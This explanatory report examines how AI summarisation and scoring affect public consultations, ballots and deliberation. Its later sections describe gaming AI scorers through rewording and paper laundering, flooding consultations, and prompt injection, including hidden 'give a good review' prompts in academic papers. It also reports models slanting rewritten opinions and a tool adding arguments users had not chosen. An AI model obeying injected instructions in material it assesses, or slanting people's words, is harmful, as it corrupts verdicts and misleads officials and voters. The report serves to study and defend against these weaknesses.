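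Across all ten questions, summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions, by 0.0364 on the scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers picked random groups of the same size instead, the gap was 0.0011. The minority gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so choosing a different model would not have helped much.

A gap of 0.036 equals about 0.3 points on the original rating scale from 1 to 5, because DeliberationJudge's scale covers eight rating points (0.036 × 8 ≈ 0.3). Its scale is wider because it also had to fit the comparisons between summaries. The gap is the same as if three in ten people with unusual opinions rated the summary one point lower. For random groups, the equivalent is fewer than one in a hundred people. The bias is modest for any one person, but it is in the same direction in every model.

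DeliberationJudge could cause some of the gap itself, if it gives low scores to unusual opinions because it interprets them less accurately. Comparing random groups can't rule this out, since most opinions in them are ordinary. A second test partly addresses this. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes were also less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. They were mostly not the people with isolated embeddings, and their opinions often resembled mainstream ones. But many of these opinions were vague or uncertain, which makes them hard to represent in any summary.

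The order of the opinions made no clear difference. In tests of GPT-5 Mini and a mid-sized Qwen3 model on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, opinions in the middle did about as well as those at either end.

### Equal space or proportional space

A summary that reflected every opinion equally well, however rare, would have no gap, but that may not be the right aim. If each of the five views on Cedar Road got 30 of the 150 words, the person who mentioned ambulances would get as much space as the 60 who worry about children. Readers might think residents were split evenly five ways, and anyone could gain space by inventing a new view. Giving each view space in proportion to its support avoids these problems, but it leaves almost no room for the point about ambulances, which could change the most minds.

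If voters use a summary to learn what other residents think, it needs to show how many people hold each view. If they use it to decide how to vote, it needs to include the good reasons, even those that only one person gave. A summary can do both by listing each distinct reason once, with the number of people who gave it. This takes more space than a paragraph of prose, and someone has to check the counts.

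*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a summary scores higher the better it covers minority clusters. Each cluster's weight would depend on how rare it was, how distinct its topic was and how important participants thought it was. The summary would lose points for leaving out a criticism that participants had flagged as important. This could keep the comment about ambulances in the summary if someone noticed and flagged it. The scheme is a design without test results, and setting its weights means deciding how much each cluster's views count.

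### Who gets left out of a parliamentary debate

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied parliamentary debates, where it matters who said what. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 members. They used old debates because they needed official translations to study the effect of language, and the Parliament later stopped publishing them.

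Some serious errors barely change a summary's score on ordinary measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues describe three people discussing whether to spend more money on doughnuts. If a summary swaps the views of the supporter and the opponent, a standard measure of similarity to the original falls only from 0.79 to 0.72. The researchers therefore had another model, Qwen3, use only the summary to reconstruct what each speaker had said, then compared each reconstruction with the actual speech. The swap lowers this score from 0.77 to 0.50.

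The comparison measures recall and precision. Recall is low when much of a speech is missing from the summary, and low recall for a particular group is a sign of inclusion bias, the systematic omission of some groups or views. Precision is low when the summary attributes things to the speaker that the speech doesn't support. Three people checked a sample of the reconstructions and found 96% accurate. The comparison is cruder. In the doughnut example, a fair paraphrase scores 0.56, only slightly more than the 0.51 for a summary that leaves one speaker out. The scores are more useful for comparing speakers in similar debates than for judging any one summary.

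A speaker's place in the debate had the largest effect. The table shows the scores that the researchers' regression predicts for the first speaker, one in the middle and the last, when the model summarises the whole debate at once and when it works in stages:

| Model | At once: first | Middle | Last | In stages: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
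| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When they summarised at once, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two small models, favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias.

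Working in stages did help. The model first summarised each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), then combined the entries under each heading, and wrote the final summary from these. Speakers in the middle gained, but part of the improvement in equality came from treating the first speakers worse. Combining the entries by heading was also essential. When Phi-4 went straight from the summaries of speeches to a final text, the predicted score for the last speaker jumped to 0.55, while the score for those in the middle stayed at 0.08.

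These results seem to conflict with DeliberationBank, where order made no difference, possibly because the two studies measured different things. In DeliberationBank, if the tenth and the five-hundredth comment make the same point, a summary that draws only on the tenth still represents both opinions. In the study of parliamentary speeches, a member whose name is missing gets no credit, even if the summary includes the same argument from someone else. Another possible reason is that speeches are much longer than comments. Order may matter less in ballot summaries, which usually don't name the people behind each point, except for points that only one person makes.

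Speakers of less widely used languages also did worse. Cunningham and colleagues sorted languages by the number of Wikipedia articles in each, as a rough guide to how much training text was available. The disadvantage remained when the models worked from official English translations and when they worked in stages. The summarising models may not be the only cause. The Parliament often translated speeches through a third language, which can lose detail, and the software that compared summaries with the original speeches is weaker in smaller languages.

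The Claude models' summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than others. Phi-4 showed the same pattern once it worked in stages. Before that, it left out too many speakers for any difference between parties to show. The difference was mainly in recall, so the summaries disadvantaged the other parties more by omitting their views than by inventing views for them. A reader could therefore check every statement in such a summary against the transcript, find them all correct, and still miss this bias.

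### Tests of the British government's Consult tool

The British government's Consult tool counts the responses that match each theme, so in principle it can report both the reasons respondents gave and how common each one was. Officials can edit its list of themes before the matching starts. The Department for Transport, which runs around 55 consultations a year, has developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute.

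Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials went through the responses, saw which themes Consult had ticked for each, and corrected the ticks. They left 60% of responses unchanged. The average F1 score, which counts both missing and superfluous themes, was 0.76. It is

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + superfluous + missing),

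so if Consult ticks themes A and B and the official adds C, the score is 4/(4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8.

Makinson and colleagues also compared the ranking of themes before and after the corrections, since officials usually care more about which themes lead than about exact counts. On average, themes moved about one place or less. In the question they chose as an illustration, no theme moved more than one place, but the two most common themes swapped. Consult counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B, while the officials counted 250 and 329. A swap like this would hardly affect a report that discusses both themes, but it could decide which of two ideas gets the last place on a ballot.

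Consult often failed to flag views that were missing from its list of themes. It could mark a response as "Other" if no theme fitted, and did so 47 times. The officials used this label 793 times and added it to 14% of responses. Some of these were mistakes or responses that were merely negative, but others raised points that the list didn't cover. The officials later said that most of those points had been on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it. So Consult had identified most of these views but lost them when it merged themes, as could happen to the comments about the clinic.

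Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a much larger test in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits and employment support. The F1 score was 0.816 between Consult and a single reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The report concludes that Consult's choices matched the reviewers' choices more closely than the reviewers' choices matched each other.

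This comparison favours Consult, because all the reviewers started from its ticks. When two people edit the same draft independently, they usually end up further from each other than from the draft. If each leaves 80% of the responses alone and changes the rest in their own way, each matches the draft on 80% of responses, but they match each other on only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A fairer test would have reviewers choose themes without seeing Consult's choices.

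Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as "None of the above", which suggests that the list, after officials had edited it, contained all the common themes. Consult also performed equally well for people with and without a disability, a useful check given the consultation's subject. But 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, and the ranking test left out every theme that covered fewer than 5% of responses to a question. A department can therefore use the evaluation to judge whether Consult will get the main themes right, but it provides little evidence about what happens to a concern that only 2% of people raise.

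### Writing the statement that people vote on

A consensus statement is a model's text about what people can agree on. When those people vote on it, the model has both summarised their opinions and drafted the proposal. If they can only accept or reject the statement, the drafter has the same power as Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter. Any text that a majority prefers to having no statement could pass, and those texts may differ a good deal.

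The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a paper by a team that includes some of its builders, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
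2. One language model uses these opinions to write many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each statement, and so how that member would rank them all.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule called the Schulze method, which always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.
5. The members see the best statements, rank them and write criticisms of the winner. The machine then writes revised statements, and the members vote again.

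The first election therefore uses predicted rankings instead of members' votes. Suppose there are five members and three statements, X, Y and Z. Two members prefer X to Y to Z, two prefer Z to Y to X, and one prefers Y to X to Z. Y is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both X and Z by three votes to two. Now suppose the model makes one mistake and predicts that the fifth member prefers X to Y. In the predicted rankings, X beats both Y and Z by three to two. If the members see only the top statement, they never see Y, the compromise that would have won.

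The rule for combining the predictions also affects which option wins. An earlier version of the system predicted a level of satisfaction for each person instead of a ranking. If four members would give option X a 6 and the fifth a 1, while option Y would get four 5s and a 4, X wins on the total, 25 to 24, but Y wins if the rule counts only the least satisfied member. Tessler and colleagues point out that an operator could use this step to give minorities more weight. They prefer rankings to totals because people can distort a total by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

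Even a perfect voting rule can only choose among the statements the first model wrote. The version the team tested rejected exact duplicates but had no other way to ensure that the statements covered the range of opinion, though other researchers have designed slates of statements with guarantees of representation. The prediction model may also be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

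In experiments with more than 5,700 people, just over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to Zaghouani. This is a real but modest advantage, since 50% would be a tie. Speed is a stronger argument for the machine, which takes seconds where a mediator needs several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements gave majorities and minorities weight in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more. This contrasts with the neglect of unusual opinions in DeliberationBank, perhaps because people who disliked a statement could criticise it before the machine revised it.

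These groups had at most five members, and their results had no practical consequences. In a group of thousands, a machine designed to find the widest agreement might produce something short and bland. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and then among the ten groups. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is better than turning 1,000 opinions into one text in a single step. But a minority view would have to survive all three rounds, and if it had an 80% chance in each, it would reach the final statement about half the time.

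Several critics object to the goal of generating consensus. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* argues that a consensus generator raises problems about what kind of agreement it produces and whether it includes everyone morally. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, Habermas did not think that discussion should be steered towards agreement, so it misreads him to name a machine after him and optimise it for agreement. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) adds that the machine gives humans a secondary role. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) see the machine as part of a wider habit of treating political problems as technical ones.

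In the Cedar Road example, nearly all 100 residents could endorse the sentence "Cedar Road should be safer for children and accessible to everyone who needs it". It would score very well on predicted agreement, but it doesn't settle whether cars can use the road. If the city put it to a vote, it could pass by a large majority, and officials could then claim support for either allowing cars or banning them.

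Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can mean more than shared opinion. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so provide an agenda for later discussion. They also say that the machine's texts are proposals for people to criticise, change or reject, and that the system is not meant to produce binding policies by itself.

This reply answers the objection only in part. A statement that describes where people disagree would be a good basis for a ballot, since it identifies the choices voters still have to make. But the tested machine selects statements by predicted endorsement, so it selects a frank description of a conflict only if that description's predicted endorsement is higher than that of a soothing compromise. The right to reject a text also protects people less when the machine has written all the alternatives. The reply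 is strongest when participants can write their own amendments, and when the statement starts a process that ends in a separate vote on specific options.

### When a model rewrites an opinion

A model can also change an argument without leaving anything out, by making it sound stronger or weaker. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having nine models turn people's arguments into social media posts and improve posts that people had already written. Eight were small or medium-sized downloadable models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The texts covered 13 contested topics, and the models had instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

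The researchers used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the rewrite. They counted only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would publish a post that contradicted them. Even these rewrites shifted opinions in consistent directions. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it moved them in favour of feminism and legal abortion and against atheism. Other models mostly moved opinions the same way, so switching models would not have made the rewriting neutral.

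Asking a model for its opinions would have revealed only part of this. The opinion a model gave when asked directly correlated at only 0.41 with the shift in its rewrites. On atheism, the models were positive when asked but tended to make people's posts more negative. To find out whether a model slants proposals, an operator has to compare the original texts with the rewritten ones.

A separate experiment shows how much a single instruction can matter. The social network X has a feature that asks its model, Grok, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast the feature's published instructions and 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 statements. When the post was pro-choice, 35% of the statements supported it and 10% opposed it. When it was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. They then removed the four guidelines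 in the instructions one at a time. The bias towards pro-life posts was no longer statistically significant without the guideline that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives".

These experiments measured changes in texts. To estimate what such changes might do to public opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model in which people repeatedly adjust their views to those of others. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average:

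next opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions they read

The number λ measures stubbornness, so someone with λ = 1 never changes their mind. The AI rewrites each opinion x before anyone reads it, pulling it towards a point ν that the AI treats as neutral:

rewritten opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

If m is close to 1, the AI changes little. When everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's influence on others adds up to the same total, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of a single rewrite multiplied by

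(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, the AI's neutral point is 0.60 and m is 0.9. One round of rewriting moves the average text by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If people are fairly easy to influence, with λ = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9, and the average opinion ends up almost 0.06 higher. If λ is 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.9. The effect of a rewrite can grow this way only if people give more weight to what they read than to their original opinion.

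The researchers also ran simulations using the connections among about 80,000 real Twitter users. They applied the shifts they had measured in Gemma's rewrites and assumed that 60% of users let the model edit their posts. On abortion, the final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the effect of a single rewrite. But the researchers invented the users' opinions and stubbornness, and a multiple can be large because the single effect is tiny. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that neither their theory nor their simulations measured whether any real person's opinion changed. For evidence on that question, they cite earlier experiments in which writing with an opinionated model affected the views people expressed.

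For a ballot, the measured shifts in wording are more relevant than the multiplier, because a voter usually reads a proposal's description once and doesn't pass it back through the model for others to read. But all voters read the same description, so any slant pushes them all in the same direction. If a warmer description persuades two voters in every hundred to switch from no to yes, a proposal that would have lost with 49% of the vote passes with 51%.

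## How submitters gain influence by writing for the model or flooding it

A submitter who expects a model to read a proposal can tailor it to the model. The request for shaded benches might begin "Older people get tired on the way to the clinic". A version for the model might begin "Key priority: a robust, cost-effective accessibility improvement, developed with local health experts", under headings copied from the city's scoring criteria. This version relies on the tendency of many models to favour polished text and impressive names. It differs from prompt injection because it doesn't give the model instructions.

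A campaign can also use volume, by sending in many versions of one view so that it looks widespread.

### Rewriting a proposal until it scores well

A submitter can write for the city's model without having access to it. They can give a different model the published criteria, ask it to write 20 versions of the proposal and score each one, and submit the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that scores across 1,000 proposals have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that wording alone moves a proposal's score with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of 20 versions then scores about 0.56 points more than the average version. If the city's model scores wording exactly as the submitter's model does, the submitter's chance of reaching the top 20 rises from 2% to about 6%. If the two models' scores for wording correlate at only 0.5, the gain in points is half as large and the chance is just under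 4%.

Most of the evidence that this works comes from peer review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which a model rewrites a whole paper from a single request. Doing this to 60 random papers from ICLR 2026 raised AI reviewers' scores, whichever models did the rewriting and reviewing. The rewritten papers contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". But some edits added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so style alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

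*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) kept each paper's scientific content fixed and changed only the presentation. Software revised each paper repeatedly, using an AI reviewer's responses as a guide. It succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by 1.21 points on average.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out that clarity is a legitimate criterion, so giving a clearer paper a higher score isn't necessarily a mistake. Most earlier studies looked for rewrites that raised scores, so they show what a determined writer can achieve, which may be much more than ordinary editing does.

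Rewording the scoring instructions probably won't solve the problem. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested model reviewers on versions of the same paper in different styles, and found that every effect kept its direction and significance when the review prompt changed. Style could have a larger effect on two-sentence pitches on a city website, but these studies didn't test such short texts.

### Writing to be quoted

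When a model summarises many texts, a submitter wants it to include their point and leave out someone else's. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call attempts to influence summaries in this way "AI summarization optimization". They describe meetings where an AI takes the notes and colleagues later treat those notes as an impartial record. People who know this can use phrases such as "key takeaway", keep their statements short, repeat them, and speak early or when the subject changes. If the software always produces a section headed "Action Items", a sentence that begins "The action item is" is likely to end up there.

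In their article, they argue from earlier research and not from an experiment of their own. They also describe the effectiveness of similar tricks for influencing chatbots' answers as limited and largely experimental. The advice about timing would fail with some models, such as the two small ones that favoured late speakers in the European Parliament debates.

Rowe (2026) argues in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics* that whoever wrote the minutes always controlled the story of a meeting, and that AI has only automated this. The clerk who used to shorten proposals for a ballot paper had similar control, but was harder for submitters to manipulate. A clerk who sees "key priority" five times on one page can ignore it, and submitters couldn't test their wording on the clerk beforehand, as they can on a copy of the model.

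*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) proposes a defence for search engines that summarise several web pages. Before writing the summary, the software checks each page against claims taken from the other pages and drops any page the others don't support. A page's writer can't choose those claims, so clever phrasing helps less. The defence suits factual questions better than proposals, because an original proposal may have no others to support it. It is also less reliable if one campaign wrote many of the other texts.

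### Thirty copies among 300 comments

Suppose that a city asks residents what it should consider when it redesigns a street, and that 270 people reply. A campaign for more parking then has a model write 30 versions of one comment and sends them under invented names. The city's model reports every theme that makes up at least 10% of the comments. To keep the numbers simple, each comment raises one theme:

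| Theme | Residents' comments | With the 30 copies | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe walk to school | 90 (33%) | 90 (30%) | 90 (36%) |
| Trade for shops | 60 (22%) | 60 (20%) | 60 (24%) |
| Access to the clinic | 42 (16%) | 42 (14%) | 23 (9%) |
| Noise at night | 28 (10%) | 28 (9%) | 28 (11%) |
| More parking | 8 (3%) | 38 (13%) | 9 (4%) |
| Various rarer points | 42 (16%) | 42 (14%) | 42 (17%) |
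| Total | 270 | 300 | 252 |

The copies get parking into the report, although only eight residents mentioned it, and push out noise, which 28 residents mentioned. Getting parking in takes 22 copies, but removing noise takes only 11, so a campaign that just wants to keep a rival concern out of the report needs fewer copies.

In the last column, the city has merged comments that look alike. This reduces the 30 copies to one, and noise returns to the report. But 20 of the people who wrote about the clinic had used a template from a disability group, and the software merges their comments into one as well. Access to the clinic falls to 9% and disappears from the report, even though 42 real people raised it.

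Software that compares spelling can make both mistakes at once. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US regulators, first removed exact copies and then any comment whose similarity to another was above 0.90. The measure is

similarity = 1 − (characters to delete or insert) / (combined length of the two texts).

If two people each add 90 characters of their own to the same 910-character template, turning one comment into the other takes at most 180 deletions and insertions. The similarity is at least 1 − 180/2,000 = 0.91, which is above the 0.90 threshold, so the software treats the comments as duplicates. Ninety characters is enough for "My son uses a wheelchair, and this clinic is the only one he can reach." One of the study's examples is a pair of comments with the same template, one from a skilled artist and one from the owner of a small animation business.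 A campaign can avoid having its comments marked as duplicates by using a model to reword the whole text until the similarity drops well below the threshold.

Removing duplicates made sense for that study because it examined the evidence in comments, and a second copy of an argument adds no evidence. It makes less sense when the city wants to know how many people hold a view.

Comparing comments by meaning instead of spelling would catch more reworded copies, but it would also wrongly flag more comments from real people. AI assistance may make these errors more common. In the paper-laundering study, the rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were, so residents who polish their comments with the same chatbot may look like a campaign. The city can't tell from the text alone whether 30 similar comments came from one person or from 30, so it has to know something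 about who sent them.

### The UK vaping consultation

In late 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. The department classed 90,835 of these as the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), no earlier peer-reviewed study had documented large-scale automated interference in an official health consultation. Almost all the bot responses were about one question, whether to restrict the sale of disposable vapes.

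Counting the bots would have reversed the result on that question. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports Maani and Gilmore's calculation that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions if DHSC had counted everyone. Without the bots, 79.6% supported restrictions, 18% opposed them and the rest didn't know. If nearly all of the remaining 27,921 respondents answered this question, supporters led by about 17,000, so opponents would still have outnumbered them if DHSC had caught only 80% of the bots.

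The study doesn't identify the technology behind the flagged responses, and nothing that DHSC released suggests a language model. As Bot Mutiny reports, every flagged response consisted of ticked boxes, with no written answers. All but two answered only three of the 71 questions that *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* counts in the consultation. A short script that repeatedly submits the same form could do this. News reports nevertheless attributed the responses to AI. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, wrote of "artificial intelligence bots", and the Guardian called it an attempt to use AI.

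Such crude methods made the bots easier to catch. DHSC says their data didn't fit the path a person takes through the form, and many identical responses arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Outsiders can't check the classification because DHSC refused to release the technical data. No one knows who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore say the pattern is consistent with earlier campaigns by the tobacco industry, but they can't attribute it to anyone. The consultation required respondents to declare any links to that industry, and 64% of those who declared links supported restrictions on disposable vapes, though they may not be typical of everyone with such links.

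A model's summary of only the written answers would not have revealed these bots, because they wrote nothing. A campaign with a language model could have filled in the consultation's 27 text boxes differently each time, at a human pace and from many addresses. People would struggle to spot these responses. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), 250 participants tried to identify social media posts by models trained further on human writing, and were right 54% of the time.

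There is less evidence that such campaigns are already common. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collected 84 cases in which AI seemed to increase the number or complexity of submissions to public bodies. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, but only a few involved organised hostile campaigns. If a city's submissions suddenly double, it may just be that more residents find them easy to write.

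### Where advocacy ends

Pressure groups have long helped supporters write to governments. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26% of individual submissions to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from a template that the tobacco and vaping industry had circulated. The researchers could find this by matching the text, which would have been much harder if the campaign had offered a tool that wrote each person a different version.

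When the European Commission consulted on stricter tobacco rules in 2026, the tobacco company Philip Morris offered people a tool called "Your Voice, Your Choice". People could reach it by scanning a code on posters in tobacco shops. It asked a few questions and wrote a first-person response for the user to send. Two Dutch broadcasters, Pointer and NOS, ran over 65,000 responses from 15 countries through AI-detection software. The software flagged 35% of them as AI-written, and 71% of the 786 from the Netherlands, according to Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* gives the overall figure as about 30%.

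The company replied that users could edit the text and decide whether to send it. Massimo Andolina, its president for Europe, argued that anyone calling the tool manipulative was questioning the right of a legitimate side of the debate to be heard, Eunews (2026) reported.

This defence is partly right. Someone who dislikes the new rules still dislikes them if a machine wrote their letter. An AI-writing detector can't tell that person from an invented one, and it would also flag someone who used a chatbot because their English was poor. According to *When Detection Fails*, astroturfing, or faking a grassroots movement, is deceptive because the apparent crowd is inauthentic.

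*Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French group on the other side of the debate, says that Philip Morris's name appeared only in small print. Only one of the eleven concerns that users could select favoured stricter rules, and in at least 50 cases the tool added arguments that the user hadn't chosen. The one-sided menu seems the least serious of these problems, since nobody expects a charity's template letter to include its opponents' best points. Adding arguments that the user didn't choose is worse, because the Commission then reads them as that user's opinion.

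The Dutch advertising watchdog ruled against the campaign in August because it broke a ban on tobacco advertising, according to TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026). The ruling therefore doesn't settle what a city should do about a similar tool from a cycling club.

Submissions from invented people or under false names are easier to judge, because they are deceptive however well or badly they are written. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* reports that officials suspected someone had sent fake submissions under the names of public health experts to a separate EU consultation on tobacco tax.

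A reasonable test for a change to a single proposal's wording is whether it would also help a human reader. Adding a map and the cost of the benches helps both the model and the voters, while repeating "key priority" helps only with the model. Mentioning local health experts is fine if they really were involved. Many edits will partly inform readers and partly play to the model, so a city would have trouble drafting a rule to punish writing for the model.

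### Who loses

If half the submitters learn to raise their scores by half a standard deviation, the other half get about 22% of the top 20 places instead of 50%, just as they would under a hidden penalty of that size. If everyone learns to do this, the gap closes, but the city has still lost some information. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that institutions have long used polish, structure and volume as rough signs that people cared enough to make an effort. Once a model can supply all three, they are weak evidence of effort, even if the institution has checked that every submitter is a real person.

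The tools could also help people who used to lose. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, notes that drafting a citizens' initiative once took a team of lawyers and now takes one person with a subscription. Altman still expects well-resourced groups to gain most, because they are best placed to "simulate the people". In the case of the benches, help with drafting may matter more than simulation, because a resident who has never written a proposal can now get a decent draft for free, while a property developer could always pay for one. But the developer can also afford to test hundreds of versions.

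Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. A city that requires verified accounts might keep out the 30 invented residents, but also some of the older people who want somewhere to sit.

Even residents who do use a model may lose personal detail from their proposals. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on proposed US regulations with human ones. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of people's, while personal experience made up 0.8% of the models' claims and 5.8% of people's. The models agreed most with government and industry, whose comments are also heavily procedural. Residents can probably reduce this loss by telling the model what happened to them and checking that the draft keeps it. Otherwise, the resident who proposed benches could end up with a proposal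 that scores well but no longer mentions that older people get tired on the way to the clinic.

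## Prompt injection: submissions that give the model orders

A submitter attempts prompt injection by adding a sentence to a proposal to tell the model which verdict to give. This differs from copying the city's scoring criteria into the proposal, which is still an attempt to make the proposal look good. The injection succeeds when the model treats the added sentence as an instruction instead of as material to assess, and the proposal's merits then hardly matter.

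### Why a model can take orders from a proposal

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a resident types a name into a web form, a well-written program sends the database the save command and the name separately, so nothing in the name can act as a command. A language model receives the operator's rules and the resident's proposal as one text, with no such barrier between them. It follows the operator's screening prompt because developers trained it to follow instructions, and it can also follow a sentence in the proposal that looks like an instruction.

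Operators can label where a submission begins and ends, and developers can train a model to give the operator's words more weight. These measures make the model less likely to follow commands in the submission, but it still might.

Organisations often protect their software by limiting who can use it. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) points out that this can't stop prompt injection in public participation, because the process depends on text from citizens. A company whose model summarises its own staff manual is much safer than a city that has to accept text from strangers with a stake in the result.

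The damage a command can do depends on what else is in the prompt. If the model scores each proposal separately, a command in the playground proposal can change only the playground's score. If the model orders a whole list, merges duplicates or summarises comments, the rival proposals are in the same prompt, so the command could also push the benches down the list or get them left out. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on screening job applications, cites work in which one document took over the comparison of several.

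Voters would probably see no sign of an injected command, because the ballot carries a new summary written by the model, and that summary is unlikely to include the command. The operator may notice only an unusually high score.

### Manuscripts, résumés and court filings

The first well-known cases come from academic publishing. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden prompts asking AI tools for a positive review. The papers came from 14 institutions (Jones, 2026, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*) in eight countries, and most were about computer science (Smithsonian Magazine, *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*).

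Some researchers have suggested that such prompts could be traps for reviewers who use AI without permission. Zhicheng Lin, who wrote a commentary on the discovery, replied that a prompt that asks only for praise looks more like an attempt to influence the verdict. Lin also cautioned that finding a prompt doesn't show how often such prompts have changed reviews, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026).

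In October 2026 such a prompt appeared in an article in the journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing in Montreal, pointed it out on LinkedIn. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, confirmed on 19 November that it had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher, citing Retraction Watch, reports that the authors had confirmed adding the prompt to a revised manuscript. Nobody has shown that an AI reviewed the article, so the prompt may have had no effect, but it got past everyone who handled the article before publication.

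Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a separate case in which Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for problems in published papers, used a simple text search to find a hidden request for a good review in a preprint. The journal version did not contain the request. A city that publishes only the final text of each proposal could also remove such evidence by accident.

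Hidden text in a submission may come from the organisers rather than the submitter. The organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, have put hidden prompts into papers to catch reviewers who use AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes one reviewer who at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors were responsible, then changed his mind when he found similar text in a second paper. A screening pipeline that automatically rejects every file with hidden text could wrongly reject submissions for the same reason, and those rejections might never be corrected.

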